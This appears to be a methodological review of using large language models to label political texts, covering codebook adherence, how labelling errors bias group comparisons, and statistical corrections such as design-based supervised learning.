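On the Pakistan and manifesto data, training raised Mistral's scores far more than rewriting the codebook did. On the US protest articles, which are much longer, training raised them only half as much as rewriting did. Each training example consisted of the codebook, a text and the correct label. On the Pakistan data, Mistral's F1 rose by 55% after about seven hours of training on one graphics card. The training used 20,978 labelled texts, but most of the improvement came from about the first tenth of them.

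A trained model might score higher because it applies the definitions more carefully, or because it has learned which labels the coders usually gave. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the same three datasets to find out which. They paired every definition with a different label, so that the definition of a riot might appear under "assassination". A model would then label riots as assassinations if it followed the codebook, and as riots if it ignored it.

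| Labels that matched | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moved definition, Mistral 7B | 10.8% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| The original name, Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| The moved definition, Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 24.5% | 0% |
| The original name, Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the remaining labels matched neither the definitions nor the original names. The Llama results show no sign that a model ten times larger solves the problem, though they come from only 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement. The larger model followed the definitions more often on two datasets but never on the manifestos, and it kept to the original names more often on all three.

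Mishra and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and repeated the test. Agreement with the original names rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Agreement with the moved definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points, and fell for both models on the protest data. The better scores therefore came mainly from learning the coders' habits. This suits a researcher who wants more labels of the same kind, but not one who has since revised the definitions, because the trained model will probably keep applying the old ones.

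Moving the definitions is a harsh test, because a codebook that puts riots under "assassination" looks like a mistake, and silently correcting it is arguably sensible. Researchers more often need a model to apply a slightly narrower definition under the usual name, and Mishra and colleagues say that they did not test new category boundaries. The elephant rule is closer to that situation because it keeps the name and adds an exclusion, and the small models failed to follow it too.

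Labelled examples in the prompt influence models much more than definitions do. When Mishra and colleagues moved all the definitions but gave Mistral examples with the old labels, its F1 against the new codebook was about 0.02. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new codebook, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. A researcher with an unusual definition should therefore include examples whose labels depend on the unusual part of that definition.

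Good results from prompts with labelled examples are weak evidence that the model follows the researcher's definition. On the Pakistan data, adding the 20 most similar labelled texts to the codebook raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Taking the most common label among those 20 texts, without an LLM, achieved 93% of that gain.

### Longer codebooks and newer models

If short definitions have little effect, a more detailed codebook might work better. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a task where small differences in wording matter. The model must classify what one party did to another in a news sentence, using 15 categories. A prisoner who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding. A model that assigns the same category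 whenever the words "hunger strike" appear will get at least two of these wrong.

Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters labelled 1,033 examples. Their mean F1 rose from 0.46 with category names alone to 0.57 with short definitions, and to 0.63 when the codebook also had examples and rules for difficult cases. But an older system, in which researchers had built the distinctions between categories into a decision tree by hand, reached 0.82.

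Despite the gains, the labels were still unstable. When Zixian He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the detailed codebook, 21% of the labels changed on a subset of 312 examples. Accuracy barely reflected these changes, rising only from 61.9% to 62.5%, because about as many labels became right as became wrong.

The models also did badly when the category names were swapped, with F1 between 0.06 and 0.19 depending on the method. This result is hard to interpret because the prompt contradicted itself. The researchers changed the name above each definition but left the original names in the general instructions and in some of the definitions. They acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of conflicting instructions.

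None of these studies ran the tests on a recent model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini family, so it is not known whether the strongest models pass. Other studies offer only indirect evidence. In tests by Nakamura and colleagues, explicit classification rules improved results only slightly, which would make sense if the models already got most of what they needed from the name and the text. In Li and Fang's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right manifesto category less than half the time, so a long codebook is still difficult. But a wrong label doesn't show whether the model ignored a definition or misunderstood the sentence. The tests are cheap to run through an API, so anyone planning a large project with a closed model could run them first.

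### When the codebook is at fault

Sometimes a model follows the codebook where the human coders did not. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) developed a procedure for finding such cases. They look for categories with unusually poor scores, read five to ten errors of each common type, and decide whether the fault lies with the model, the codebook or the reference label. They rewrite an entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the errors, and then test the new wording on other texts.

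They started with the codebook on violence in Pakistan, which they gave to Llama 3.3 70B. Of the events that coders had labelled "other", the model gave only 42% the same label and labelled 30% as assassinations. The codebook defines an assassination as a deliberate, targeted killing, but a clarification adds that the label applies when someone finds a body with bullet wounds or signs of torture. This is a good reason to label unexplained killings as assassinations. The coders had apparently wanted evidence that the killer singled out the victim, but the clarification doesn't mention that requirement.

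Tai and Li added this condition and gave clearer rules for "other". F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on 1,045 new texts. They left another weak category unchanged because the problem seemed to be in the reference labels. Coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants.

The second codebook sorts statements about summits of European Union leaders by whether they claim credit, share credit, shift blame or only describe. One clause classed sentences about what Europe "must" or "should" do as description, but another allowed credit for future actions. Resolving this contradiction raised average F1 on new texts from 0.65 to 0.68. Replacing the category names with codes such as "L001" made little difference here, which suggests that Llama 3.3 70B can follow definitions when no familiar category name conflicts with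 them.

A codebook that suits one model may not suit another. The changes to the Pakistan codebook also helped Gemma 4 31B, a Google model from 2026, but the change to the European one did not produce the same gains. When Tai and Li revised the codebook further for Gemma, its F1 for shared credit rose by 0.04 and Llama's fell by 0.03. They caution that a higher F1 means only that a model reproduces the reference labels better. Experts on the subject would have to judge whether the new wording captures the concept better, and Tai and Li did not have people apply the revised codebooks independently.

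### Political content that models code well and badly

Definitions cause fewer problems when the text contains clear signs of the category. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) compared three tasks on German news: deciding whether a text was political, whether it concerned a given issue such as inflation or the invasion of Ukraine, and whether it supported or opposed a climate policy or protest movement. The table shows agreement among the human coders and the accuracy of three LLMs and a small classifier trained for each task.

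| Task | Human alpha | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political or not | 0.83 | 89% | 87% | 88% | 91% |
| Issue | 0.80 to 0.99 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| Stance | 0.54 to 0.62 | 75% | 76% | 72% | 62% |

The small classifier is accurate enough for the first two tasks and uses a tiny fraction of the energy, so Puschmann and Meyer recommend the simplest model that works well enough. LLMs are worth using for stance, which journalists usually express indirectly if at all. The drop in accuracy on stance is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only texts on which the coders agreed for the first two tasks but used the majority label for stance, which left in more of the hard cases.

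The errors on the easiest task, identifying political texts, fit the idea that models apply ordinary meanings instead of the researcher's definitions. Puschmann and Meyer defined "political" narrowly, as an explicit mention of political actors or topics, usually tied to political institutions. This excluded many cultural and personal questions that others would call political. The three LLMs found 94% to 97% of the political texts, but 13% to 18% of the texts they marked as political did not meet the definition. A general tendency to apply labels too often can't explain this, because on the issue task the same models produced hardly any false positives and missed 16% to 20% of the relevant texts. The trained classifier, which had learned the boundary from labelled texts, produced false positives and false negatives equally often on the political task.

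### Human coders and ordinary meanings

F1 measures how closely a model's labels match human labels, not whether the model applied the researcher's definition. In the ACLED example, the model's labels match the coders' on 98% of the articles even though it doesn't use the rule on violence. Llama applied the codebook as written to unexplained killings in Pakistan, but its labels differed from the coders'.

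People also come to a codebook with their own idea of what a protest is. The codebook on European summits supports this. Its original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but Tai and Li report that independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Much of what the original coders knew was evidently not in the text. An LLM also has only the text, so it is unfair to count it as the model's failure when it misses rules that the team agreed on in conversation. Zixian He and colleagues also did not test people with reordered entries or swapped names. Coders who knew that the swap was deliberate could probably cope with eight categories, but with 142 they would surely make mistakes too.

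The reply is right about untrained coders, but the problem still matters. A supervisor who notices that a student is counting strikes as protests can explain the rule and check the next batch. Adding the same rule to a prompt may change nothing, as happened with small models in the elephant test, so the researcher has to check whether it had any effect. If the students who produce the reference labels also drift towards the everyday sense of "protest", they make the same errors as the model, and the usual comparison between the two may not reveal them.

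A random validation sample is a poor way to detect this, because it contains few texts on which the two meanings differ. In the ACLED example, 250 randomly chosen articles would include about five violent protests. The researcher could search the collection for words such as "riot" and "clashes", have someone who knows the definition label a hundred of the results, and score the model separately on those articles.

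## How labelling errors change a study's conclusions

Researchers usually label texts to answer questions about groups, such as whether one party opposes Section 230 more than another. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the answer will be right. Suppose 60% of party A's tweets and 50% of party B's oppose the law, and a model correctly labels 85% of the opposing tweets and 85% of the others. It would label 57% of party A's tweets as opposing the law (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15) and 50% of party B's (0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.15). The study would therefore find a difference of 7 percentage points when the real difference is 10.

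Errors like these are fairly harmless because Party A still appears more opposed, and a researcher who knows the error rates can recover the true shares by subtracting 0.15 from each reported share and dividing the result by 0.70.

Labelling errors become a problem when the model makes more mistakes with one party's tweets than with the other's. In the table, each party has the same number of tweets, and only the model's accuracy on party B's tweets that do not oppose the law changes.

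| Party B's non-opposing tweets labelled correctly | Overall accuracy | Reported for party A | Reported for party B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| 75% | 82.5% | 57% | 55% | 2 points |
| 65% | 80% | 57% | 60% | −3 points |

At 75%, most of the difference is gone. With 1,000 tweets from each party, a gap of 10 points would be unmistakable, but a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. At 65%, party B seems more opposed, although overall accuracy has fallen by only 5 points. The simple correction no longer works either, since it changes the 55% for party B to 57% instead of 50%.

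### Why errors differ between groups

A model may label one group's texts less accurately because they are longer, more sarcastic or in a language the model handles badly. The group's identity may also affect the labels. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) argues that when a statement names a party, a model uses the name as a cue for its label. The paper replicates an earlier study in which human coders did the same.

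Labelling errors sometimes follow the pattern a researcher wants to study. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examines LLM labels of online conversations and finds that the models' errors make it look as if addressing someone as "you" leads a conversation to escalate. Checking agreement with human labels did not reveal the problem, and correcting for the measured error rates did not remove it.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to show how much such errors can matter. In these records, a new drug made an allergic reaction more likely, and three artificial labellers marked which records mentioned a reaction. The true regression coefficient was 1.0, so the drug multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.

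| Accuracy | Errors | Estimated coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | 15% of all labels, at random | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 93.6% | Missed 25% of reactions with the drug, 1% without it | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 93.8% | Missed 3% of reactions with the drug, 30% without it | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate labeller gave the estimate closest to the truth because its errors were unrelated to who took the drug. The two more accurate labellers had almost the same accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation shows that such distortions can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

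### Two published studies with new labels

Yang and Wang also replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight LLMs. One study was a randomized trial of a literacy program with 5,494 first and second graders in 30 American schools. Using trained graders' scores of the children's essays, the study had found an effect size of 0.44 on argumentative writing in social studies. The effect remained statistically significant with every LLM's scores, but it ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B.

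All eight model estimates of the effect were below the human one, so averaging them would not have recovered it. Random scoring errors may explain part of the shortfall, because they widen the spread of scores, and researchers usually divide by that spread to calculate an effect size. Agreement with the human graders did not show which model would come closest to their estimate. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the graders', at 0.73, but gave a rather modest effect, while Gemma's correlated at 0.65 and gave the largest.

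The other study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news and blames outsiders for bad news. With labels from crowd workers, Russian officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to feature in good news than in bad. Labels from some LLMs, including GPT-OSS-120B, reproduced this result. Labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite result: officials were more likely to get the blame for bad news.

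Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on half of the news fragments, too many to be just a few hard cases, so they must have applied "attributed to Russian officials" differently. The original labels came from a crowd, so the models that reproduced the published result may not have labelled best. But a researcher who chose Gemma would have reported the opposite of one who chose GPT-OSS-120B, using the same texts and the same statistical analysis.

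### How often the conclusion is wrong

Two studies are too few to show how common this is, so Baumann and colleagues repeated the exercise on 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including Gilardi and colleagues' data and Törnberg's tweets. They ran 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another. About half of the groups were based on information in the original dataset, such as the author's gender, and the others were based on keywords. One keyword hypothesis was that tweets containing "Trump" are more likely to present content moderation as a problem.

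For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran one regression on the human labels and another on the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They counted the LLM's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one in any of three ways:

- a false finding, where only the LLM's labels gave a statistically significant difference (a Type I error)
- a missed effect, where only the human labels gave one (a Type II error)
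- a reversed effect, where both did but in opposite directions (a Type S error).

They call a wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings "LLM hacking", even when the researcher is honest. The risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion with a reasonable combination picked at random:

risk = (false findings + missed effects + reversed effects) ÷ 2

The rate of false findings is a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels gave no significant difference, while the other two rates are shares of the hypotheses for which they did. Dividing by two gives the two sets equal weight.

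| Source of labels | False findings | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. For the smallest models the figure was about 50%, hardly better than for random labels. Random labels seldom produce a false finding because their errors are unrelated to group. GPT-4o's labels produced more than three times as many false findings as random labels did, which suggests that its errors were often related to group.

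Even when GPT-4o correctly found a significant difference, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of its estimates were within 10% of the human estimate.

The 31% is an average over hypotheses that Baumann and colleagues generated, many from keywords, so it does not measure how many published findings based on LLM labels are wrong. The risk varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humor to above 65% for some models on ideology and framing. The rate in published studies might be lower if researchers mostly look for large differences, or higher if journals prefer surprising results.

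### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Results near the significance threshold were the least trustworthy, with error rates approaching 70% around p = 0.05. This is partly because of how the study defines errors. If the human labels give p = 0.06 and the model's give p = 0.04, the result counts as a false finding, though the two estimates may be almost identical. Labels from a second team of human coders would often have crossed the threshold too. But error rates remained substantial far from the threshold, where such near-misses cannot explain them.

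More accurate labels lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion, but the risk could remain high even when the F1 score was high. Some labels for whether tweets by members of Congress were about politics had an F1 of 0.96 and still carried a 16% risk. In one task with 489 essays, labels with an F1 of 0.93 carried a 50% risk. These are weighted F1 scores, which can stay high even when a model misses much of a rare category. Some models' labels also carried a higher risk than labels with the same F1 but purely random errors.

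Baumann and colleagues used a regression to see which features were associated with wrong conclusions. Together, the features explained only about 15% of the variation. Whether there was a significant difference to find accounted for most of that 15%, followed by the task, the distance from the threshold and the F1 score. The type of prompt (whether it included examples and how detailed it was) accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation.

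That is a reason not to expect a longer prompt to correct a study's conclusions, but wording can still matter. In Reiss's tests, rewording an instruction changed many of GPT-3.5's labels. A prompt that improves the labels also raises F1, so the regression attributes that benefit to F1 rather than to the prompt.

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 that gave advice on LLM labelling. Only four mentioned that labelling errors could lead to false conclusions in the statistical analysis. Of the 93 papers, 85 recommended LLMs for labelling, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those 85 did not address validation.

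### Searching for a result

A dishonest researcher could exploit the differences between models. Baumann and colleagues call a wrong result feasible if at least one of their combinations of model and prompt produces it. They found that someone who tried them all could obtain:

- a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels
- no significant difference for 98.1% of those that had one
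- a significant difference in the wrong direction for 68.3% of those that had one.

At least one combination also led to the correct conclusion for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a difference and 96.2% of those with one.

These figures are high partly because there were many attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false finding, at least one would turn up 99% of the time. With only the seven best models, false findings were feasible for 69.7% of the hypotheses and missed effects for 68.1%. These rates are still alarming because each attempt costs little and readers see only the one the researcher reports. Running the same search with human coders would require hiring and training 90 teams.

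Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models, prompts and settings before the analysis and reporting the results from all of them. This makes it much harder to search deliberately for a combination that gives a desired result. It does little to protect an honest researcher who registers one model in advance and whose model happens to make errors that lead to a wrong conclusion, so they also recommend, as do Yang and Wang, repeating the main analysis with several models.

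### The human labels behind the 31%

Most of the reference labels in this study came from experts, research assistants and crowd workers. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of error. For many tasks, though, only one person had labelled each text, so there were no disagreements to find. If those coders were harsher on one group than on another, labels from a model that treated both groups alike would lead to the right conclusion, but Baumann and colleagues would count it as wrong.

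The risk figures therefore measure the rate of disagreement with one set of human labels. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk could be higher or lower, and report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. This problem affects the feasibility figures less, because when two models give significant results in opposite directions, at least one is wrong regardless of the human labels.

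### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

If a model's errors can be more common in any group, a researcher needs a correction that works without knowing how the errors are distributed. Naoki Egami and three colleagues proposed the best-known one, design-based supervised learning (DSL), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). They showed that even when labels are 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals can contain the true value in only 40% of repeated studies, instead of the intended 95%.

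The researcher has people label a random sample of the texts, compares their labels with the model's, and uses the differences to correct the whole collection:

corrected label = model label + (R ÷ p) × (human label − model label)

Here a label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. R is 1 if the text is in the human-labelled sample and 0 otherwise, and p is the text's chance of being selected.

Suppose a model labels 50,000 tweets and marks 30% of them, or 15,000, as positive. People label a random 500, so p is 0.01. The other 49,500 tweets keep the model's label because R is 0. Sampled tweets also keep it when the human and model labels agree. If the model marked a sampled tweet as positive but a person marked it as negative, the corrected label is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99.

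The value −99 makes sense as part of a total, though not as a description of one tweet, because each sampled tweet stands for 100 tweets in the collection and one error in the sample stands for about 100 unseen errors. If 8% of the sample (40 tweets) are false positives and 2% (10 tweets) are missed positives, the corrected total is 15,000 − 4,000 + 1,000 = 12,000, or 24% of the collection.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. With a large collection, the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reduces to this for the corrected share:

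√((0.10 − 0.06²) ÷ 500) ≈ 0.014

The 0.10 is the model's error rate, and the 0.06 is the gap between false positives and missed positives. Without the model, the researcher could report the share of positives among the 500 human labels. That estimate has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 500), or about 0.019. The 95% interval is roughly 21% to 27% with the model and 20% to 28% without it.

The researcher would need about 950 human labels to reach a standard error of 0.014 without the model. The model's 50,000 labels therefore replace about 450 human labels, which is useful but far from replacing the coders altogether. Having the model label another 450,000 tweets would hardly improve the estimate, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample of 500 human-labelled tweets.

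With a poor model, this simple correction can be less precise than using the human labels alone. If the model wrongly marked 15% of the tweets as positive and missed another 10%, for example, the standard error would be about 0.022. The full DSL method reduces this risk by first learning to predict the human label from the model's label and other information, such as the author's party. It then uses that prediction in the formula in place of the model's label.

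The method also corrects errors that differ between groups. In the 75% row of the opening example, the model's shares are 57% for party A and 55% for party B. In a random sample, on average, 6% of party A's tweets would be false positives and 9% false negatives, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for party B. Subtracting the false positives and adding the false negatives gives the true shares of 57 − 6 + 9 = 60% for party A and 55 − 12.5 + 7.5 = 50% for party B. For a regression, the researcher uses the corrected labels in place of the originals.

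### Drawing the sample

The correction is valid only if the researcher draws the texts at random and knows each one's chance of selection. The chances can differ, so the researcher can sample more heavily from one party or from texts that are difficult for the model, as long as the formula uses the correct selection probability for each text. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that hand-picking the most recent or most ambiguous texts invalidates the correction. Dropping the sampled texts on which coders disagree would also invalidate it, because the remaining texts would no longer represent the collection.

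Missed positives are the hardest errors to measure. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of the postings in a collection belong to the category of interest, and the model misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate would depend on them. False positives are easier to measure because the researcher can read a sample of the texts the model marked positive.

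Several other methods use the same idea. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the final estimate instead of each label, and for a simple share like the 24% above it gives the same answer as the formula. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that researchers who use an LLM to measure a concept cannot draw valid conclusions from its output alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that it can help to keep the model's probability for each label. A text with a 55% chance of being positive and one with a 95% chance both become "positive" if the researcher keeps only the label, which leaves less information for the correction.

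### The cost in missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels to reduce wrong conclusions. Replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever they existed helped little, leaving false findings at 30% or more. Using 100 human labels and no LLM reduced them to around 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a method related to DSL that estimates how much to rely on the model's labels, reduced them to the intended 5%.

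However, the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix of human and LLM labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

The two-party example shows why corrected estimates so often miss real differences. The table gives the chance of missing the real 10-point difference when the model is again right on 75% of party B's non-opposing tweets. The calculation assumes a very large collection, the simple correction and a sample split equally between the parties.

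| Human labels | Chance of missing it, human labels alone | Chance of missing it, corrected LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 78% |
| 500 | 38% | 23% |

No method can reliably detect a 10-point difference with 100 human labels. An uncorrected analysis treats every LLM label as correct and so reports far too little uncertainty. As a result, it finds more real effects than a corrected one, but also more effects that do not exist. The corrected analysis therefore misses more real effects mostly because it reports uncertainty accurately, not because the correction is flawed.

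In this example the correction still does better than the human labels alone, but in Baumann and colleagues' tests it did not on average. Model quality may explain part of the difference, since a weak model adds noise. Many of the datasets were also small. When a task has only 2,000 texts, 1,000 human labels already cover half of them, so the model's labels add little.

In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared two correction methods, DSL and PPI, with using human labels alone. They used four datasets, with labels from BERT and three LLMs, and measured how close each approach came to the coefficients from a fully human-labelled dataset. On average, both corrections came closer than human labels alone. DSL did best on average but was less consistent. On a dataset about misinformation, it did worse than both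 alternatives at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why.

Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues used at least 200 human labels because the corrections were unstable with fewer. Baumann and colleagues used as few as 25. DSL will probably not help much when a researcher has only 50 or 100 human labels.

### Three reanalyses from November 2026

The newest LLM that Baumann and colleagues tested dates from 2025. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran similar tests with later models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three datasets labelled entirely by humans. They computed the same regression coefficient from the human labels, from each LLM's labels, and from each LLM's labels after using DSL and a small portion of the human labels to correct them.

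| Texts | Question | Uncorrected LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets by American legislators | Are Republicans more uncivil? | Wrong sign with all ten combinations of model and prompt |
| Articles, for political threat | Did threats become more common over time? | Close with GPT-5.5 and examples in the prompt; too high or too low with several others |
| Campaign advertisements | Do incumbents run more or fewer negative ads? | Close with the best models, too high with others |

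The result for incivility is the most worrying. According to the human labels, Democrats' tweets were more uncivil than Republicans'. All ten sets of LLM labels showed the reverse, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. A researcher who did the usual check of repeating the analysis with another model would have become more confident in a result that the human labels contradict.

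DSL brought the estimates back to within about 0.02 of the human benchmark, even for a version of GPT-5.5-mini that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets, but the uncertainty was large. The next table shows the width of the 95% interval for the party difference when people had labelled 10% of the tweets (about 290).

| Labels used | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels for all tweets | 0.08 |
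| Human labels for 10%, no LLM | 0.25 |
| The same, with the best LLM and DSL | 0.30 |
| The same, with the worst LLM and DSL | 0.46 |

On this task, a researcher with 290 human labels would have done better without an LLM. Even the best LLM made the interval 20% wider than using the human labels alone, and researchers can't be sure in advance which LLM is best. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore combined three open models, Gemma, Llama and Mistral, in a small regression that predicts the human label. The resulting interval was 23% narrower than with the best single LLM, but only about as narrow as with the human labels alone. The comparison also favors the combination, because the researchers fitted its weights on human labels for a separate half of the dataset.

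Timoneda and Vallejo Vera stress that the correction recovers the right estimate, while Baumann and colleagues stress that it misses real effects. Both can be true, because an estimate that is right on average can still have an interval so wide that it includes zero. Both teams conclude that researchers have to label a fair number of texts by hand.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had better results with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Without any correction, it nearly matched the human benchmark on incivility, with an interval almost as narrow. But they had trained it on human labels for about 90% of the tweets at a time, far more than the 10% sample used to correct the LLMs' labels. Those human labels also came from the same coders who set the benchmark. For a collection of millions of texts, they recommend labelling enough to train RoBERTa and then using the same labels for DSL.

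### Correcting without human labels

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, propose a method that uses labels from at least three different models instead of human labels, which would help when human labels are hard to obtain. If the models make their mistakes independently, researchers can estimate how often each one is wrong from the pattern of agreement among them. For example, if two models usually agree and a third often differs from both, the third probably has a higher error rate, and the researcher can adjust for it.

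The new method goes further than a majority vote, which reduces errors but still treats the winning label as correct. In a simulation based on political advertisements, the 95% interval from a majority vote of the three best labels contained the true value 1.8% of the time, while the new method's interval contained it 94.8% of the time. The simulated errors were independent by design, so the method was tested under ideal conditions.

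Egami and Shin then used real data: 1,412 online complaints from a study of whether Chinese officials conceal accusations of wrongdoing. Experts had marked which complaints accused officials of the prefecture, the level of government below the province. The outcome was whether a complaint was reported to a higher level.

| Labels used | Coefficient | How often the 95% interval contained the benchmark |
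|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for all complaints (the benchmark) | −1.039 | |
| One LLM, uncorrected (three tried) | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15% to 57% |
| DSL with 500 expert labels | −1.279 | 98% |
| Three LLMs, no expert labels | −0.844 | 86% |

According to the expert labels, accusing prefecture officials lowered the odds of upward reporting by 65%. Without correction, estimates of this reduction based on LLM labels would have ranged from 32% to 85%, depending on the model. The new method came reasonably close to the expert benchmark without using any expert labels, but its intervals contained the benchmark 86% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

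The method's weak point is its assumption that the models make independent errors. Egami and Shin relax it by allowing all the models to make errors on the same kinds of texts, as long as measured features of the texts capture what makes them hard to label. They also advise using models from different families, although two of the three in their test came from OpenAI.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that LLMs often mislabel the same texts. Of the incivility tweets that at least one of two LLMs mislabelled, both models were wrong on an average of 52%, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The five best LLM setups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the collection. When models share a mistake, their agreement looks like evidence that they are right. Some of the overlap in errors may disappear once the method takes text features into account, but a researcher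 without human labels cannot easily tell how much. Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a small set of expert labels when the method's assumption about errors is in serious doubt.

### When the human sample contains errors

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) assumes that the human labels are correct instead of making assumptions about the model. In the incivility data, all ten sets of LLM labels showed Republicans as the less civil party, while the human labels showed Democrats as less civil. DSL changes every estimate to agree with the human labels. This corrects the estimates if the human coders were right, but it reproduces the coders' bias if they judged one party's tweets more leniently than the other's.

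*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to cover mistakes in the human labels. The researcher randomly selects some of the human-labelled texts for adjudication, a more careful decision about the label, and uses the resulting changes to correct the human labels in the same way that the human labels correct the model's. This helps when coders are careless or poorly trained, provided the adjudicated labels are right. It does not help when careful experts would still disagree because the text allows more than one reading. For such texts, Nakamura and colleagues have developed bounds that do not require one true label for every text.

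## When human coders disagree with one another

In a speech at the United Nations, a delegate calls global warming "a grave threat to humankind's survival". A researcher wants to know whether the speech presents climate change as a security issue. One coder says yes, because few threats are more serious than a threat to survival. Another says no, because the speech doesn't mention war, conflict or the Security Council. Both have read the codebook carefully, but it doesn't settle the question.

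Most methods for scoring or correcting a model's labels assume that every text has one correct label. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some texts have none, and that people and models tend to disagree about the same texts. They conclude that a researcher should not automatically side with the human coder when a model and a human differ. They show fairly convincingly that recent models agree with careful but untrained coders about as well as such coders agree with one another, but they have less evidence about trained teams.

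### Fourteen studies and one codebook for everyone

The texts came from 13 articles published in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025, plus the study of UN speeches on climate change, added as a hard case. For each study, the team picked one category and drew 100 texts at random. The three authors, all PhD students in political science, labelled every text yes or no, as did 13 models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 (2026).

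The human coders and the models used the same codebook. The human coders did not train together, discuss hard cases or look anything up, because that would have given them information the models lacked. The table shows how well the human coders agreed with one another on seven of the 14 tasks.

| Category | Human alpha | Average agreement between two coders |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
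| Taxes as a cost of climate policy | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Climate change as a security issue | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Agreement between the coders was mostly low. Only one of the 14 tasks reached 0.80, and only three reached 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff suggested for tentative conclusions. Rare categories explain some of the low values, but not the one for emotive rhetoric, where the coders agreed about as often as they would by chance.

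The team divided the tasks into two groups of seven by how closely the human coders agreed (alpha), and compared the models with each coder separately. The figures for the models exclude Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model.

| | Alpha among the human coders | Alpha between models and human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven more reliable tasks | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven less reliable tasks | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

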